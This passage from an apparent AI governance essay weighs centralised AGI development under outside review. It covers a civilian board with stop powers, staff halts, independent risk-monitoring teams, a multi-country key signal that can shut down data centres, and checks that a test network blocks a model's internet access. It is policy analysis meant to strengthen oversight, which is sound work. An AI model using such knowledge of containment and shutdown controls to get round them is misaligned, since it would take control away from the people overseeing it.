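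A safer way to continue would be to treat a test's isolation as a claim that someone has to check. Before a model enters the test network, a separate team could try to reach the internet from inside the network. The network should block outside connections, whatever anyone has told the model about them, and an alarm should stop the run if one gets through. The developer and the contractor should also agree in writing who is responsible for each check, and who must tell the victims and the public if a check fails.

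### One builder and several review teams

If more builders make a race worse but more reviewers don't, it seems natural to have one builder and several review teams. The developer would keep a single set of weights in one well-defended place, and reviewers would go there. The most detailed plan of this general kind is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous but takes no position on whether the American government should centralise AGI development.

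Under this plan, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project. The project's scientists would have to persuade the board that the system was safe before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and before the system got access to new data or tools. Each time, a supermajority would have to agree to continue. If the scientists couldn't make a convincing case, even if that was because nobody yet knew how to make one, the project would have to wait.

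Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run at once. To keep it stopped, they would have to justify the halt in writing within an hour and then get approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. This resembles letting any one reviewer trigger a short pause but setting a higher bar for a long one. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power, but a false alarm that lasts an hour does little damage.

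Two further teams would watch the project. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would take no part in managing the risk, so the people measuring the danger wouldn't also have to justify accepting it.

The plan partly solves the developer's conflict of interest, because the people who want to go ahead wouldn't make the final decision. It does less about shared blind spots. The audit team and the risk-monitoring team have different jobs, so only one of them would examine most questions. Both would also work inside the project and hear the same briefings. The government could instead set up two risk-monitoring teams with separate staff and methods, each writing its estimate before seeing the other's. There is a precedent in Los Alamos and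 Livermore, two laboratories that criticise each other although the same government owns both.

A government project meant to reach AGI before China would also have a strong incentive to find its systems safe. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one standard for pausing without fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. But if the tests were inconclusive, the project could still accept more risk for fear of a foreign rival, and the board might share that fear.

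Bostrom's 2025 paper proposes "open global investment" instead of a state project. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host government would regulate the companies and could block dangerous work, but would promise not to seize them. Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one company or several. He hopes rival countries would feel less need to race against a company they partly owned, which would amount to lowering *e* in the racing model.

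But shared ownership isn't the same as independent review. Shareholders gain when the company launches a profitable product, and Bostrom wants political and business leaders to hold shares so that they will defend the company from confiscation. They might also defend it from a regulator who had good reason to stop it. It could help if nearly everyone owned a share, because the owners would then bear much more of the harm from a disaster. But they would need votes as well as profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes each and 9% carried ten, that 1% would carry about 85% of the votes.

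The paper also mentions a technical safeguard that could give outsiders real power. Several countries would each hold a digital key, and the company's data centres would keep running only while enough countries regularly sent a signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the project down. Bostrom suggests this mainly to protect foreign investors from the American government. It could equally enforce a pause for safety if the countries had reviewers who could tell them when to use it.

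William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested Intelsat, an international consortium that built a global satellite network, as a model for an AGI project. As Bostrom describes it, member countries received votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it, while a separate chamber gave each country one vote. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained influence over time. An AGI project with this structure could let each major member send its own review team, and the teams would have different employers and probably different training.

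Intelsat never had to keep secrets as dangerous as an AGI project's, though. Bostrom doubts that a civilian project with staff from all over the world could stop spies from stealing a model before it was safe to use. The members' reviewers would need less access than its engineers, which should reduce the risk of theft but wouldn't remove it. A joint project also wouldn't end the race by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat, and countries outside an AGI consortium could do the same.

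Reviewers could also become less independent if there were only one developer. Today, a reviewer that upsets one developer can still hope to work with the others, but with a single project it would have no alternative. To stay independent, it would need a legal right of access and an income that the project couldn't cut. Reviewers might also become harder to find, because many of today's reviewers learned how frontier models work at companies that a merger would absorb.

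Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the main training and the safety tests, and requiring it to share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. This is mainly meant to prevent a monopoly, but it would also give people outside the project recent experience of building powerful systems, and some of them could review the project.
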